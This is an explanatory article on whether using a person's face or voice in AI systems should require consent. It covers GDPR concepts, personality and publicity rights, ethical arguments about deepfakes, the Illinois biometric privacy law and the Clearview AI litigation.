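# Consent for AI-generated likenesses and personal data: the case for treating a person's likeness as protected data

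## Likeness, personal data and consent: the basic ideas

Consent for AI-generated likenesses is the question, in data protection law and AI governance, of whether anyone who puts a real person's face, voice or other personal data into an AI system should first need that person's agreement. A likeness is a recognisable representation of a particular person, by face, body, voice or manner. Painters and impersonators have long made likenesses, but image and voice generators now let a user with one photograph or short recording of a person produce a realistic video of them within minutes, without filming them. Lawyers often call the result a digital replica, and the press calls it a deepfake.

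In February 2026, 61 data protection authorities reminded companies in the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026) that systems generating pictures of identifiable people must comply with existing data protection and privacy rules. The signatories objected to realistic images made without people's "knowledge and consent". Their list of expectations covers safeguards against misuse, transparency, removal on request and extra care for children, but it does not include a duty to ask the depicted person first. Whether such a duty should exist, and when it should apply, is still disputed.

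### When a picture of someone is data

Much of the vocabulary comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 4 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Physical features can identify someone even without a name. "Processing" covers almost anything one can do with data, including collecting, storing, altering, publishing and erasing it. The duties fall mainly on the "controller", whoever decides why and how the data is processed.

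A photograph of a recognisable person easily fits this definition, as does a recorded voice. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data* (2007), from an EU advisory body of regulators, gave surveillance footage and taped telephone-banking instructions as examples. The regulators added that information need not be true to be personal data. They were interpreting an older directive and had credit files in mind more than synthetic video, but the point still applies. A fabricated picture of a real woman at a party she never attended is information about her, even though it is false.

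Biometric data is a much narrower category. PANELFIT's *Biometric data*, guidance from an EU-funded project, splits the GDPR's definition into four criteria. The material must be personal data, result from specific technical processing, concern someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. A beach snapshot in an online album doesn't qualify because it hasn't undergone that technical processing. If face-recognition software then measures the face in the snapshot and turns it into a template, a list of numbers that a computer can compare with other templates, the template meets all four criteria. Recital 51 of the GDPR, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, makes the same distinction for photographs. The Article 29 Working Party likewise counted the pattern of a fingerprint, but not the finger itself, as biometric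 data.

The distinction matters because Article 9 of the European Union's regulation prohibits the processing of sensitive data unless one of ten exceptions applies, the first being explicit consent. Sensitive data includes information on health, religion, political opinions and sex life. It also includes biometric data, but only where the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. A face-swapping tool may measure a face as closely as a border-control camera does, but nobody uses its measurements to identify the person, so it is at least doubtful that the biometric part of Article 9 applies. Haley Fine argues in *Emerging AI governance considerations in creative industries* that privacy and biometric laws generally have a related problem, because legislators wrote them for companies that capture an identifier from a person, whereas a generator creates a synthetic one.

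A picture can still be sensitive data because of what it implies. In 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian online marketplace, publi24.ro, that used a woman's photographs and telephone number and falsely claimed she offered sexual services. She sued, and in December 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that the claim about her sex life was sensitive data whether or not it was true, according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2025). By that reasoning, a fake nude of a real person would probably be sensitive data too, even if no software had measured the person's face.

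### What counts as consent

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The EDPB's *Process personal data lawfully*, a guide from the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's regulators, explains what each word requires:

- Freely given: the person can refuse, or change their mind, without suffering for it. Employees generally cannot consent freely to a request from their employer.
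- Specific: the agreement covers a stated purpose. A streaming service that collected viewing habits to recommend films must ask again before it passes them to advertisers.
- Informed: the person knows who wants the data, which data, for what purpose and who will receive it, and knows of the right to withdraw.
- Unambiguous: the person does something to signal agreement. A box that the company ticked in advance does not count.

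Article 7 also requires the controller to be able to prove consent and to make withdrawing it as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. For online services offered to children under 16, a parent must agree, though member states may lower that age to 13. Sensitive data requires explicit consent, meaning a clear statement rather than consent inferred from conduct.

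The right to withdraw is the part of consent that is hardest to apply to AI training. A company can easily delete a photograph from its files, but it has no comparably simple way to remove what a model has learned from it. The EDPB advises that if an organisation cannot genuinely let people withdraw consent, it should treat this as a sign that consent is the wrong legal basis. This advice could support either finding another legal basis for training or not training on people's data until withdrawal works.

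Consent is only one of six legal bases for processing personal data. A controller may also process data where this is necessary to perform a contract with the person, to comply with a legal obligation, to protect someone's life, or to carry out a public task. The sixth basis, legitimate interests, matters most for AI companies. It allows a company to proceed without asking if the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. This is not enough for sensitive data, because legitimate interests is not among the exceptions in Article 9. One of those exceptions covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. It helps a company that wants to use a selfie its subject posted openly, but much less if somebody else posted the picture.

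People can object to processing based on legitimate interests. In AI training, that right usually takes the form of an opt-out, which allows use until the person objects. An opt-out differs from asking first in how it treats people who don't respond. Suppose a company wants to train on photographs of a million people, and nine in ten never read its notice. If it has to ask first, it can use the pictures of at most 100,000 people. With an opt-out, it can use those of at least 900,000, even though people's wishes are the same in both cases. An opt-out also presupposes that people know about the use, but someone who appears only in other people's photographs may have no account, receive no notice and have no setting to switch off.

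EU governments want to write the more permissive rule into the GDPR. On 21 October 2026 they agreed on a negotiating position that includes a new article expressly letting companies develop and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), many developers already rely on that basis, but its legality for training has been contested. The change is not yet law, and the European Parliament does not expect to settle its own position until February 2027. The governments also rejected a European Commission proposal to narrow the definition of personal data, according to *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White). If their version prevails, a recognisable face will remain personal data, but it will be harder to argue that training on it already requires consent.

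### Three kinds of law that protect a likeness

Continental European countries have long treated a person's image as part of the person, under what lawyers call personality rights, which predate data protection law. DLA Piper's *Deepfakes and the law* (2026), a law firm's comparison of several countries, explains that in Germany nobody may distribute or publicly display a person's image without that person's consent. The firm reads this as covering AI-generated images whenever a viewer would recognise the person. In Spain, making or manipulating an image without permission can be unlawful even if nobody publishes it.

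American law came to treat likeness largely as a commercial matter. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait a flour company had put on 25,000 posters. The public outcry led to a state statute the next year against using a living person's name or picture in advertising or trade without written consent. In 1953 a federal appeals court held that baseball players could license their photographs exclusively, and gave the right its present name, the right of publicity. Protection for voices came later, when Bette Midler won an appeal in 1988 against Ford, which had hired a backup singer to imitate her. A jury awarded her $400,000. Rijo (2026) recounts this history in *Explaining right of publicity* and notes that protection is uneven, with 35 states recognising the right as of 2020, on varying terms.

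| | Who holds it | What it stops | Can the holder sell it? | Can heirs use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection (GDPR) | Any identifiable living person | Processing personal data without a legal basis, at any stage | No; a person can consent, and can withdraw | Not under the GDPR itself; Spain and Italy give relatives or chosen representatives some control |
| Personality rights | The depicted person, famous or not | Publishing an image or voice without consent; in Spain, also making it | Usually not, though the holder can permit particular uses | Relatives can act for 10 years in Germany and 80 in Spain |
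| Right of publicity | The person whose identity someone exploits, in states that recognise the right | Commercial use without consent | The holder can license it, even exclusively; outright sale depends on the state | Depends on the state: 20 years in Virginia, 70 in California, 100 in Oklahoma |

The categories in the table overlap in places. German courts, for instance, let heirs inherit the commercial value of a dead person's image, which brings that part of a personality right close to the American model. But the practical differences are large. A schoolteacher whose former partner posts a humiliating fake video of her can do little with a right of publicity, because the partner is not selling anything. A personality right serves her well once the video is public. Data protection is the only one of the three with a general claim to cover the earlier stages, when a company gathers photographs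 and trains a model on them, but consent is only one of several legal grounds it recognizes for using personal data.

### How a model produces a likeness

A generator can draw on what it learned in training. In a common design, the training program adds random noise to a captioned picture and has the model estimate the noise. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the next estimate slightly better. After many millions of pictures, the weights encode general patterns, such as how light falls on a cheek or how a face changes as the head turns. They also encode links between names and faces that appear together very often, so a user can get a picture of a film star by typing only the star's name, unless the company blocks the request. A person who appears in only a few photographs usually leaves no such link, although models sometimes memorise individual pictures,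 especially those repeated many times in the training data.

The other way is to supply the likeness when the system is used. The user uploads a photograph of the person, called a reference image, and the system converts it into numbers that steer the new picture towards that face without changing the model's weights. Voice cloning works similarly. The system extracts pitch, timbre and accent from a short sample and then speaks whatever text the user types. Some tools combine the two methods by letting the user briefly train a small add-on with about a dozen photographs. None of these methods requires the person to be famous, and a reference image works even for someone whose pictures no AI company has ever collected.

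### One photograph, four points of consent

Suppose a friend photographs Marta on a beach and posts the picture publicly. An AI company's software then copies it into a collection of images. This is the first point at which the law could require consent, and it is hard to say whose. The friend accepted the website's terms, but Marta did not, and the friend's agreement does not count as hers. If the company also measures her face to recognise her elsewhere, it has created biometric data, and the stricter rules apply.

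Training is the second point. Even if Marta had agreed to let the company store her picture, perhaps for an image search engine, training a generator is a new purpose and would need a new agreement wherever consent is the legal basis. Her photograph will probably have a very small effect on the model, and nobody will be able to generate her face by typing her name. She may still object to the use of her picture in a product she dislikes, but this is a different complaint from objecting to a fake of herself.

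The third point is generation. A colleague saves the beach picture, uploads it to the generator as a reference image and asks for a picture of Marta drunk at an office party. DLA Piper argues that the depicted person's explicit consent is the only tenable legal basis for most deepfakes, with possible exceptions for journalism, art and satire. A company could demand proof of that consent before it produces the image. Chinese rules require only that providers remind users to obtain the person's informed and express consent before they alter a face or voice. The GDPR also has a gap at this stage, because it does not apply to an individual's purely personal or household activity. It might not cover a colleague who made the picture for private amusement, though it would still cover the company running the generator.

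The fourth point is sharing, which both the colleague and the platform do once he posts the image. The Russmedia case shows how demanding a consent rule for sharing can be. The marketplace removed the false advertisement within an hour of the woman's complaint, but other websites had already copied it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Data protection* (2025), a press release on the judgment, an online marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before it publishes them. If the advertiser is not the person concerned, the marketplace must refuse publication unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It is unsettled how far these duties extend. Lewis Silkin (2025), a law firm, doubts that all of them bind publishers who had no reason to expect sensitive material, and finds the duties unclear for ordinary personal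 data, which may well include Marta's office-party picture.

Consent given or refused at one of these points has little effect at another. If Marta refused to let any company train on her photographs, and every company complied, the colleague could still make much the same picture. The generator learned what faces look like from other people, and it needs Marta's face only when the colleague requests the image and supplies her photograph. He could do the same with a generator trained only on pictures of paid, consenting models. If Marta did agree to training, the colleague still wouldn't have her permission, because letting a company learn from her photograph doesn't mean agreeing to appear in whatever its customers request.

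## Why using a likeness should need consent: the main arguments

Marta can complain about the company that trained a generator on her beach photograph and about the colleague who depicted her at a party she never attended. An argument that justifies her complaint about the colleague may not justify the one about the company. The five main arguments for consent differ mostly in which of these complaints they support, and few support the complaint about training.

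### Control over information about oneself

In December 1983, West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of a planned national census that many citizens opposed. But it struck down rules that let officials reuse the answers for other purposes, such as correcting local population registers. The judges derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's protection of dignity and personality. Under this right, each person decides in principle who may disclose and use data about them. The judges reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them will behave more cautiously, and may, for example, skip a meeting if they expect the authorities to record who attends. They also thought that no data was trivial any longer, because computers can combine harmless items into a revealing profile. *Data as Likeness* (Takhshid, 2024) gives a later example,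 in which location records can reveal which taxi drivers are Muslim because those drivers stop at prayer times.

Applied to likeness, the argument runs:

- Premise 1: People can act freely only if they can foresee and influence what others know about them and do with that knowledge.
- Premise 2: Pictures and recordings of a person are information about that person, which others can combine with further information.
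- Conclusion: Nobody should use a person's likeness without that person's consent.

This conclusion goes further than the premises allow, because people can also influence what happens to their data through notice, a right to object or a ban on certain uses, none of which requires prior consent. The German judges also described personal information as a picture of social life that does not belong to one person alone, and they let parliament override the new right for important public purposes. It is also doubtful how many choices about consent a person can sensibly make, a problem that is most acute in the British bill on digital twins.

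The argument is strongest when someone learns something about Marta, as when face-recognition software finds her in a stranger's photograph. It is much weaker as an objection to training an image generator on her picture. Unless the generator has memorised the picture, it has learned only general patterns from it, such as how wet hair reflects light, which reveal nothing about her.

### Dignity and self-representation

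In 1890 two American lawyers, Samuel Warren and the future Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, proposed a right to privacy after newspapers printed pictures of a private wedding. As Takhshid recounts, they wanted the law to protect a person's "inviolate personality" even when the injury was purely mental and nobody had taken property or broken a contract. Georgia's highest court accepted such a right in 1905, after a photograph of an artist appeared in an insurance advertisement without his knowledge.

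Those lawyers and judges were dealing with real photographs. They did not have to explain what is wrong with realistic footage of something that never happened. The philosopher de Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, tries to do so:

- Premise 1: Everyone must respect other people's will in matters that concern them, and must never treat them merely as tools. (This is Immanuel Kant's principle.)
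- Premise 2: A person's face and voice are central to who they are, both in their own eyes and in the eyes of others.
- Premise 3: A realistic replica can show that face and voice doing things the person would refuse to appear doing.
- Conclusion: Making such a replica against the person's will wrongs them, whether or not it damages their reputation.

To support the premise about faces, de Ruiter cites interviews with women depicted in fake sex videos. One desperately wanted to say that it wasn't her, and explained that a face that moves and reacts is far more convincing than a doctored still.

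This conclusion is narrower than a consent rule. De Ruiter asks whether the person would object, whether the replica deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. A replica can pass this test even if nobody asked the person, as long as their disapproval was not known, foreseeable or probable. *Promising for patients or deeply disturbing?*, an article on grief therapy, applies the same standard to the dead. It accepts a therapeutic replica of someone who never objected while alive, if the patient clearly benefits. A replica can also be wrong even when the person consents. De Ruiter imagines an extremist politician who consents to a fake recording of himself insulting a minority, secretly ordered by his own campaign team so that he can stir up hatred and still deny having said it.

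A legislator might prefer a consent rule anyway, because asking is the most reliable way to find out whether someone objects, and a company that runs a generator for millions of strangers cannot reliably guess. But the argument gives Marta no basis for a complaint against the company that trained on her photograph, since de Ruiter locates the wrong in the new data that represents a person, not in the photographs used to produce it.

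### Replacing someone's paid work

A studio can now film a low-paid extra and replace the extra's face and voice with those of a more expensive actor or one who has died. Preminger and Kugler (2024), in *The Right of Publicity Can Save Actors from Deepfake Armageddon*, describe this as direct competition between performers and their own replicas. Some performers welcome replicas. Bruce Willis let a company called Deepcake put his digital twin in a Russian telecommunications advertisement, and Val Kilmer, who had lost his voice to throat cancer, commissioned a clone of it. Other performers have less say over how their likenesses are used. Studios allegedly proposed to pay extras one day's wage to be scanned and then reuse the scans forever. Hollywood actors who went on strike in 2023 demanded protection from AI, among other things.

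- Premise 1: Performers are entitled to set the terms on which others profit from their work and reputation.
- Premise 2: A replica lets a producer profit from a performer's looks, voice and reputation without hiring the performer.
- Conclusion: The producer should need the performer's agreement, and should normally have to pay for it.

This argument works well for Willis but hardly at all for Marta, who has no market to lose. Benabou (2026), in *Deepfakes and Private Rights in the Perspective of EU Law*, objects to extending such a right to everyone. She argues that intellectual property rewards creative effort or investment, and that having a face takes no effort, though models, singers and athletes may be exceptions.

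The argument also doesn't cover part of the threat to performers. If a studio fills a crowd scene with synthetic people who resemble nobody in particular, extras still lose their wages, but the studio has used no likeness that would need consent. Where consent is needed, a powerful employer can often get it on terms that are poor for the performer. Preminger and Kugler therefore want a separate, explicit licence for replicas, so that a studio can't rely on broad wording in contracts that actors signed before anyone imagined such uses.

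### Treating real and generated pictures alike

A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data in European law. A realistic generated picture identifies its subject equally well, so if the law should treat like cases alike, it should be personal data too. Benabou takes this view of any image, voice or name that can identify someone, and a Canadian ruling on the chatbot Grok treats a false image as personal information.

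The argument so far is sound, but it doesn't establish a need for consent, which is only one of the legal bases for using personal data. Benabou notes that data law gives depicted people other tools, including a right to be told about a replica and a right to have it erased. Consistency therefore supports applying whatever rule already governs photographs, which for training may well be an opt-out. Justifying a consent rule requires showing that photographs themselves should need consent, and that depends again on the arguments about control and dignity.

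### Acting before the damage

The false advertisement in the Russmedia case outlived its prompt removal, because other websites had copied it. Cases like this suggest a further argument:

- Premise 1: A replica can do most of its damage within hours, and later remedies seldom undo it.
- Premise 2: Defamation law offers a remedy only after someone has published a false statement that harms a reputation.
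- Premise 3: A duty to obtain consent applies before anyone makes or shares the replica.
- Conclusion: The law should require consent in advance instead of relying on claims for damages.

Benabou draws a similar contrast between personality rights, which people can exercise before a use, and tort claims, which require proof of harm afterwards. But a duty to get consent beforehand doesn't by itself prevent misuse. Marta's colleague can ignore a consent rule as easily as he can ignore defamation law, and in both cases she will probably find out only when the picture is already circulating. To prevent this, somebody has to check for consent before the picture is made, and the company running the generator is the obvious choice because every request passes through its system. Checking in advance also burdens people who mean no harm. Benabou, writing about a property right in likeness, asks who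 would photograph an event with 10,000 people if each of them could claim exclusive rights in the picture. The timing argument is therefore a good reason to require checks from a few companies that handle many requests, but a poor reason to require them from everyone with a camera.

### Takhshid's proposal: personal data as likeness

The arguments so far start from likeness and ask whether the law should protect it as data. Takhshid, an American law professor, runs the comparison the other way and argues that personal data is a form of likeness. Her reason is practical. When she wrote in 2024, the United States had no comprehensive federal privacy law, and people who sued over data collection often relied on a tort, or civil wrong, called intrusion upon seclusion. That tort requires a "highly offensive" intrusion, and several courts had dismissed data collection as routine commercial behaviour.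 She proposes to use a different tort, appropriation, which makes people liable if they take another's name or likeness for their own use or benefit. The proposal has five steps:

1. Appropriation protects a person's identity, and a name or picture is only one way of using it. American courts have extended the tort from photographs to an imitation of Bette Midler's voice and, in 1992, to a Samsung advertisement with a robot that resembled the game-show host Vanna White.
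2. Companies now exploit people's data more than any other aspect of their identity. Courts should therefore recognise a "digital persona" made up of that data.
3. Only data that identifies a particular living person, or could do so, belongs to the persona. Courts would judge this case by case, as New York's highest court did in 1984. An advertisement had shown a mother and daughter bathing, seen from behind, and the woman's husband had recognised them at once. The court held that a jury could find them identifiable without their faces.
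4. Accepting a website's terms doesn't amount to consent for every later use, and neither does posting a picture publicly. A man with a genetic condition was able to pursue a claim against the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal, who had mimicked a selfie from the man's public Instagram page.
5. The tort gives claimants standing, meaning the right to bring a case in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the Supreme Court required a concrete harm closely related to one that American courts have traditionally recognised. People whose credit files wrongly linked them to a terrorism list could not sue if the company had not yet sent the files to anyone. Appropriation is a traditional wrong, and it requires neither publication nor, in most states, proof of financial or emotional injury.

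The step about standing has some support in case law. In 2022, a federal court in Illinois let claims proceed against Clearview AI, which had collected more than three billion photographs and turned the faces in them into searchable templates. The court compared violations of a state biometric law to the older privacy torts and rejected the company's argument that harm required disclosure to a third party. The ruling was preliminary, and free speech, the main dispute over the NO FAKES Act, remains an obstacle to any right of this kind.

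Extending the argument from identity to data is much more doubtful. Samsung's robot advertisement worked because it made viewers think of Vanna White, whereas a log of Marta's movements on a company's server makes nobody think of Marta. Takhshid anticipates a version of this objection, that data is valuable only in bulk. She replies that large collections still contain identifiable people and that companies build them from individual records. Both points are true, but they show only that the data could identify Marta, not that the company profits from her identity.

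William Prosser, the scholar who classified the American privacy torts in 1960 and on whom Takhshid relies, wrote that the appropriation tort concerns a name "as a symbol of his identity" and not "as a mere name". Clearview easily meets this test, because the commercial value of a face template comes from identifying one person. A company that trains a generator on a million beach photographs could replace Marta's picture with somebody else's and do just as well, so on Prosser's distinction it's hard to see what the company has appropriated.

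### Three hard cases

A hand-painted caricature, an advertisement with a consenting lookalike and a private sexual image each challenge the arguments in a different way. The table omits the timing argument because that argument concerns when the law should act, and another argument is needed to explain why using a likeness without consent is wrong.

| Does the argument call for the depicted person's consent? | Caricature painted by hand | Advertisement with a consenting lookalike | Sexual replica that nobody but its maker ever sees |
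|---|---|---|---|
| Control over information | No | Hardly: it reveals nothing about the person resembled | No: nobody learns anything |
| Dignity (de Ruiter) | No: it is not realistic footage | Doubtful: it uses no data about the person resembled | Yes, if ignoring her will is enough; doubtful, if the wrong needs an audience |
| Replaced work | Rarely | Yes, if the person could have sold the endorsement | No |
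| Treating pictures alike | Yes, if being recognisable is enough | Yes, if viewers take the model for the other person | Yes, though the GDPR exempts household activity |

Caricature is a problem for the argument from consistency. A good caricature makes a politician identifiable, so if identification is what counts, cartoonists need a legal basis too. Benabou notes that the GDPR has no specific exception for parody, although it requires member states to make room for artistic expression. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, tries to draw a principled distinction between such art and AI generation. He argues that a painter interprets the subject through the painter's own skill and perception, whereas a generator uses the subject's face as raw material for a performance the subject never gave. He calls this use of a face "algorithmic conscription". His distinction permits even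 a realistic oil painting copied from a celebrity's photograph.

The distinction is hard to apply when a user asks a generator for a caricature. The software processes the politician's photograph, so the result seems impermissible under Kirkpatrick's account. It seems permissible under De Ruiter's, because the right she defends covers only hyper-realistic footage. Her answer is better for lawmakers, because it would be strange to require consent for a crude AI cartoon but not for a photorealistic painting of the same man, which is far more likely to mislead or humiliate him.

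Disputes over lookalikes are older than AI. In the 1980s Christian Dior ran an American advertisement with a model who strikingly resembled Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis. The model had agreed to pose, but Onassis had not consented, and she sued under New York's privacy statute, which protected a "portrait or picture". According to Takhshid, the court sided with Onassis because the statute prohibits exploiting someone's identity by any visual means. Voice assistants have since raised the same issue. In 2024 Scarlett Johansson complained that OpenAI had released a voice very like hers after she declined to provide one. OpenAI said it had hired another actress, who was speaking in her natural voice.

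A rule that examines only the data going into a system cannot deal with such cases, because every recording may come from someone who agreed. But requiring consent for any resemblance would be unfair to the other actress, who shouldn't need a more famous woman's permission to earn a living with her own voice. The Midler judgment suggests a workable limit, which is to cover only deliberate imitation. The court held only that a seller may not deliberately imitate a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. With image generators, the user's request often shows what he intended. If he typed a person's name or uploaded her photograph, he meant to depict her, and if he did neither, the resemblance may be an accident. A rule based on intent would also protect Marta, without requiring her to be famous.

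The private image is the hardest of the three. Kirkpatrick takes it from the philosopher Carl Öhman. A man makes a pornographic replica of a woman from pictures she posted herself, using a system that guarantees no one else will ever find out. It does not affect her reputation, feelings or income. Kirkpatrick still thinks the man wrongs her, much as a trespasser wrongs a homeowner by walking through the house without touching anything. Kirkpatrick also compares the case to forging a cheque. If you owe me £50 and I forge your signature on a cheque for £50, I receive only what I am owed, but I have made a decision that was yours to make. Benn, in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, likewise argues that people can object to someone making sexual images from their pictures.

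This argument will mostly persuade people who already share the intuition. Kirkpatrick supposes that most people do but cites no survey, and he concedes that some readers will see the act as only a technical extension of sexual fantasy. He calls this a stalemate and offers his account to those who agree that the act is wrong. That is a weak basis for a general law. The weakness may not matter much in practice, because no real system can guarantee that a file will never leak, and the risk of a leak is an ordinary reason to forbid making the file.

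### The alternative: prohibit the harms

If the worst replicas are wrong because they deceive people, abuse them sexually or take their trade, the law could prohibit those harms without protecting likeness itself. Two recent European offences partly take this approach, though both also mention consent. As Benabou explains, Article 226-8 of the French penal code, amended in 2024, punishes people who share a generated image of someone without consent, but only if the image is neither obviously generated nor labelled as such. Italy's new offence, which carries one to five years in prison, is narrower still, because the replica must be capable of misleading people and must also cause the victim unjust harm.

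One advantage of this approach is that caricatures, crowd photographs and showing a hairdresser a stranger's picture all stay lawful without a list of exceptions. Another is that nobody has to decide how close a resemblance must be. The approach also avoids a weakness of property-style consent rules that Benabou stresses, which is that a replica licensed by a celebrity may deceive the public as thoroughly as an unlicensed one.

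Defenders of consent reply that a list of harms will always have gaps. Kirkpatrick describes a case in which someone re-creates a pornographic actor's published scene frame by frame, using a body double and the actor's face. The replica reveals nothing new and shows nothing that the actor did not do. Kirkpatrick thinks a disclaimer would not help, because admitting to a forgery doesn't make it permissible. The example does less to weaken the case for a harm-based law than it seems to, because the copy competes with the actor's own film and a law against unfair competition could cover it. Parliaments can also ban a whole class of images, such as sexual replicas made without consent, because such images usually do harm, without requiring each victim to prove an injury.

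A law aimed only at deception, sexual images and lost work would miss some fairly ordinary cases. Suppose Marta's colleague writes "made with AI" across the party picture and shows it only to people who know she wasn't there. The picture deceives nobody, isn't sexual and takes no work from her, so that law would give her no claim, although harassment law might help if he kept doing it. A consent rule would give her a claim straight away. Anyone who thinks she should have one needs a reason to protect likeness as such, and de Ruiter's argument is the best available. People who think she must put up with the picture, as she would have to put up with an unkind drawing, don't need a general consent rule.

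## Illinois: written consent before a face or voice is measured

Since 2008, companies in Illinois have needed written consent before they measure someone's face or take a voiceprint. Legislators were thinking of finger-scan payments rather than AI generators. According to the findings in the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), companies were testing these payments in grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. Legislators worried that people can replace a stolen Social Security number but not a stolen fingerprint. Individuals can sue under the Act, and their cases are good evidence of how companies respond when they are required to ask first.

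### What the Act requires

The Act binds private individuals and companies but not state or local government. Anyone who wants to use biometric data must:

1. Publish a policy for destroying the data once its purpose is met, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.
2. Tell the person in writing what it is collecting, for what purpose and for how long.
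3. Get a written release from that person before collecting anything. An electronic signature is enough.
4. Never sell the data or otherwise profit from it, and disclose it only with consent or in a few listed situations, such as under a warrant.
5. Protect the data at least as carefully as other confidential information.

A person can claim $1,000 from a company that negligently violates their rights and $5,000 from one that does so recklessly or intentionally, or their actual losses if those are higher. The company may also have to pay the person's legal fees. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that people can sue even if the violation did not injure them, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *Listen Up*.

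The release is stricter than ordinary website terms. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a claim that Meta had secretly captured Facebook users' voiceprints, because the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he opened his account. In Illinois such a general agreement shouldn't be enough, because the notice must mention the biometric data and give a specific purpose. But the Act is more lenient than European law towards employers, who may make signing the release a condition of the job.

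The ban on profiting has no exception for consent. Read literally, it would stop a voice-cloning company from earning money with an actor's voiceprint even if the actor agreed and received a share. Some courts have read it more narrowly, but the wording fits badly with a market in licensed voices.

### Photographs and the templates made from them

The Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, or hand or face geometry. It excludes photographs, so a company can copy Marta's beach picture without a release. Companies have argued that a face template made from a photograph is exempt too, because the Act also excludes information "derived from" the excluded items.

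A federal judge in Illinois rejected this argument in 2017, in a case about Google Photos. He reasoned that the definition lists a scan of face geometry separately and doesn't require the company to scan the person's face directly. One plaintiff had no Google Photos account and appeared only in someone else's pictures. Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld* reported that in 2020 another judge let six of eight claims proceed against IBM, which had measured faces in photographs from Flickr. The Act can therefore protect people like Marta, who never dealt with the company and whose picture someone else posted.

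### Clearview AI

Clearview AI sells what it calls a search engine for faces. Circuit Judge Hamilton (2026) describes in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* how the company copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and turns the faces into "facial vectors". A customer who uploads a picture of an unknown person gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the person's name, friends, religion or politics.

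Face-search systems generally work in three steps. Software finds the face in a picture and straightens it. A neural network then converts the face into a template, usually of several hundred numbers. Its developers have trained it to produce similar templates for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for different people. Finally, the system looks for the stored templates closest to the new one. Suppose each template had only three numbers, and Marta's beach picture gave (0.2, 0.9, 0.4). A still from a shop's security camera gives (0.3, 0.8, 0.4), which is 0.14 away from Marta's template and 0.97 away from a stranger's at (0.9, 0.1, 0.7), so the search returns Marta.

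Clearview asked none of these people for consent. Several groups sued after the *New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020, and the American Civil Liberties Union settled a separate case in 2022. That settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois Act, and it requires an opt-out for Illinois residents. Clearview now sells only to government agencies and their contractors, and it still doesn't ask people for consent. The Act may not cover much of the company's remaining business in Illinois, because it exempts contractors while they work for state agencies or local governments.

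The class action ended in a stranger bargain. The mediator, a retired judge, attested that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars, so the lawyers negotiated for a share of the company. Under the settlement:

- The class would receive the value of a 23% stake if Clearview went public, merged or sold itself.
- A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake, or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval, by September 2027 at the latest.
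- Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the money, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else in the United States one.
- Clearview accepted no new limits on its business.

The class valued the company at about $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth about $51.75 million. Even before lawyers' fees, that would pay the Act's $1,000 minimum to fewer than 52,000 people. Clearview had collected more than three billion photographs. None of the eight original class representatives agreed to the deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four others.

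Under the settlement, people who had complained about being in the database would have earned more if the database sold better. Public Citizen, a consumer group acting for two class members, objected that the settlement required people to endorse the activity they had sued over. Schaack's *Injury Equity* (2025) presents such deals as a way for lawyers to recover something from companies that could not pay a judgment. Both Public Citizen's description and Schaack's are fair.

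On 13 July 2026 the federal appeals court in Chicago threw out the approval on the narrower ground that nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would get one share each. Hamilton found nothing inherently wrong with paying in equity or with leaving Clearview's business alone. The case went back to the lower court, and the class has no approved settlement.

European regulators could fine Clearview without a private suit. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview, which has no office in the European Union, denied that European law applied to it. France added a €5.2 million penalty in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with its order. By late 2025 there was no public sign that any of the four countries had collected its fines.

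### How the damages grow

The sums in the Act become large when multiplied across many scans. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle that a company violates the Act every time it scans someone without a release, not only the first time. Reginald Clay, who sued the railway company Union Pacific, alleged about 1,500 fingerprint scans. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* (BIPA is the Act's usual abbreviation) points out that at $5,000 per scan, his claim alone came to $7.5 million.

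The judges in the White Castle case recognised the danger of "annihilative liability" but left it to the legislature. According to JD Supra's *BIPA Cases*, they also said that courts need not award the full amount, and saw no sign that legislators had wanted damages to destroy a business. In August 2024 Illinois amended the Act so that repeated collection of the same data from the same person, by the same method, counts as one violation. The table applies the old and new rules to Clay's number of scans and to an imaginary employer with 200 workers.

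| Maximum damages for unlawful collection | Every scan counts (2023 ruling) | One recovery per person (2024 amendment) |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, 1,500 scans, negligent | $1.5 million | $1,000 |
| One worker, 1,500 scans, reckless or intentional | $7.5 million | $5,000 |
| 200 workers, 1,500 scans each, negligent | $300 million | $200,000 |

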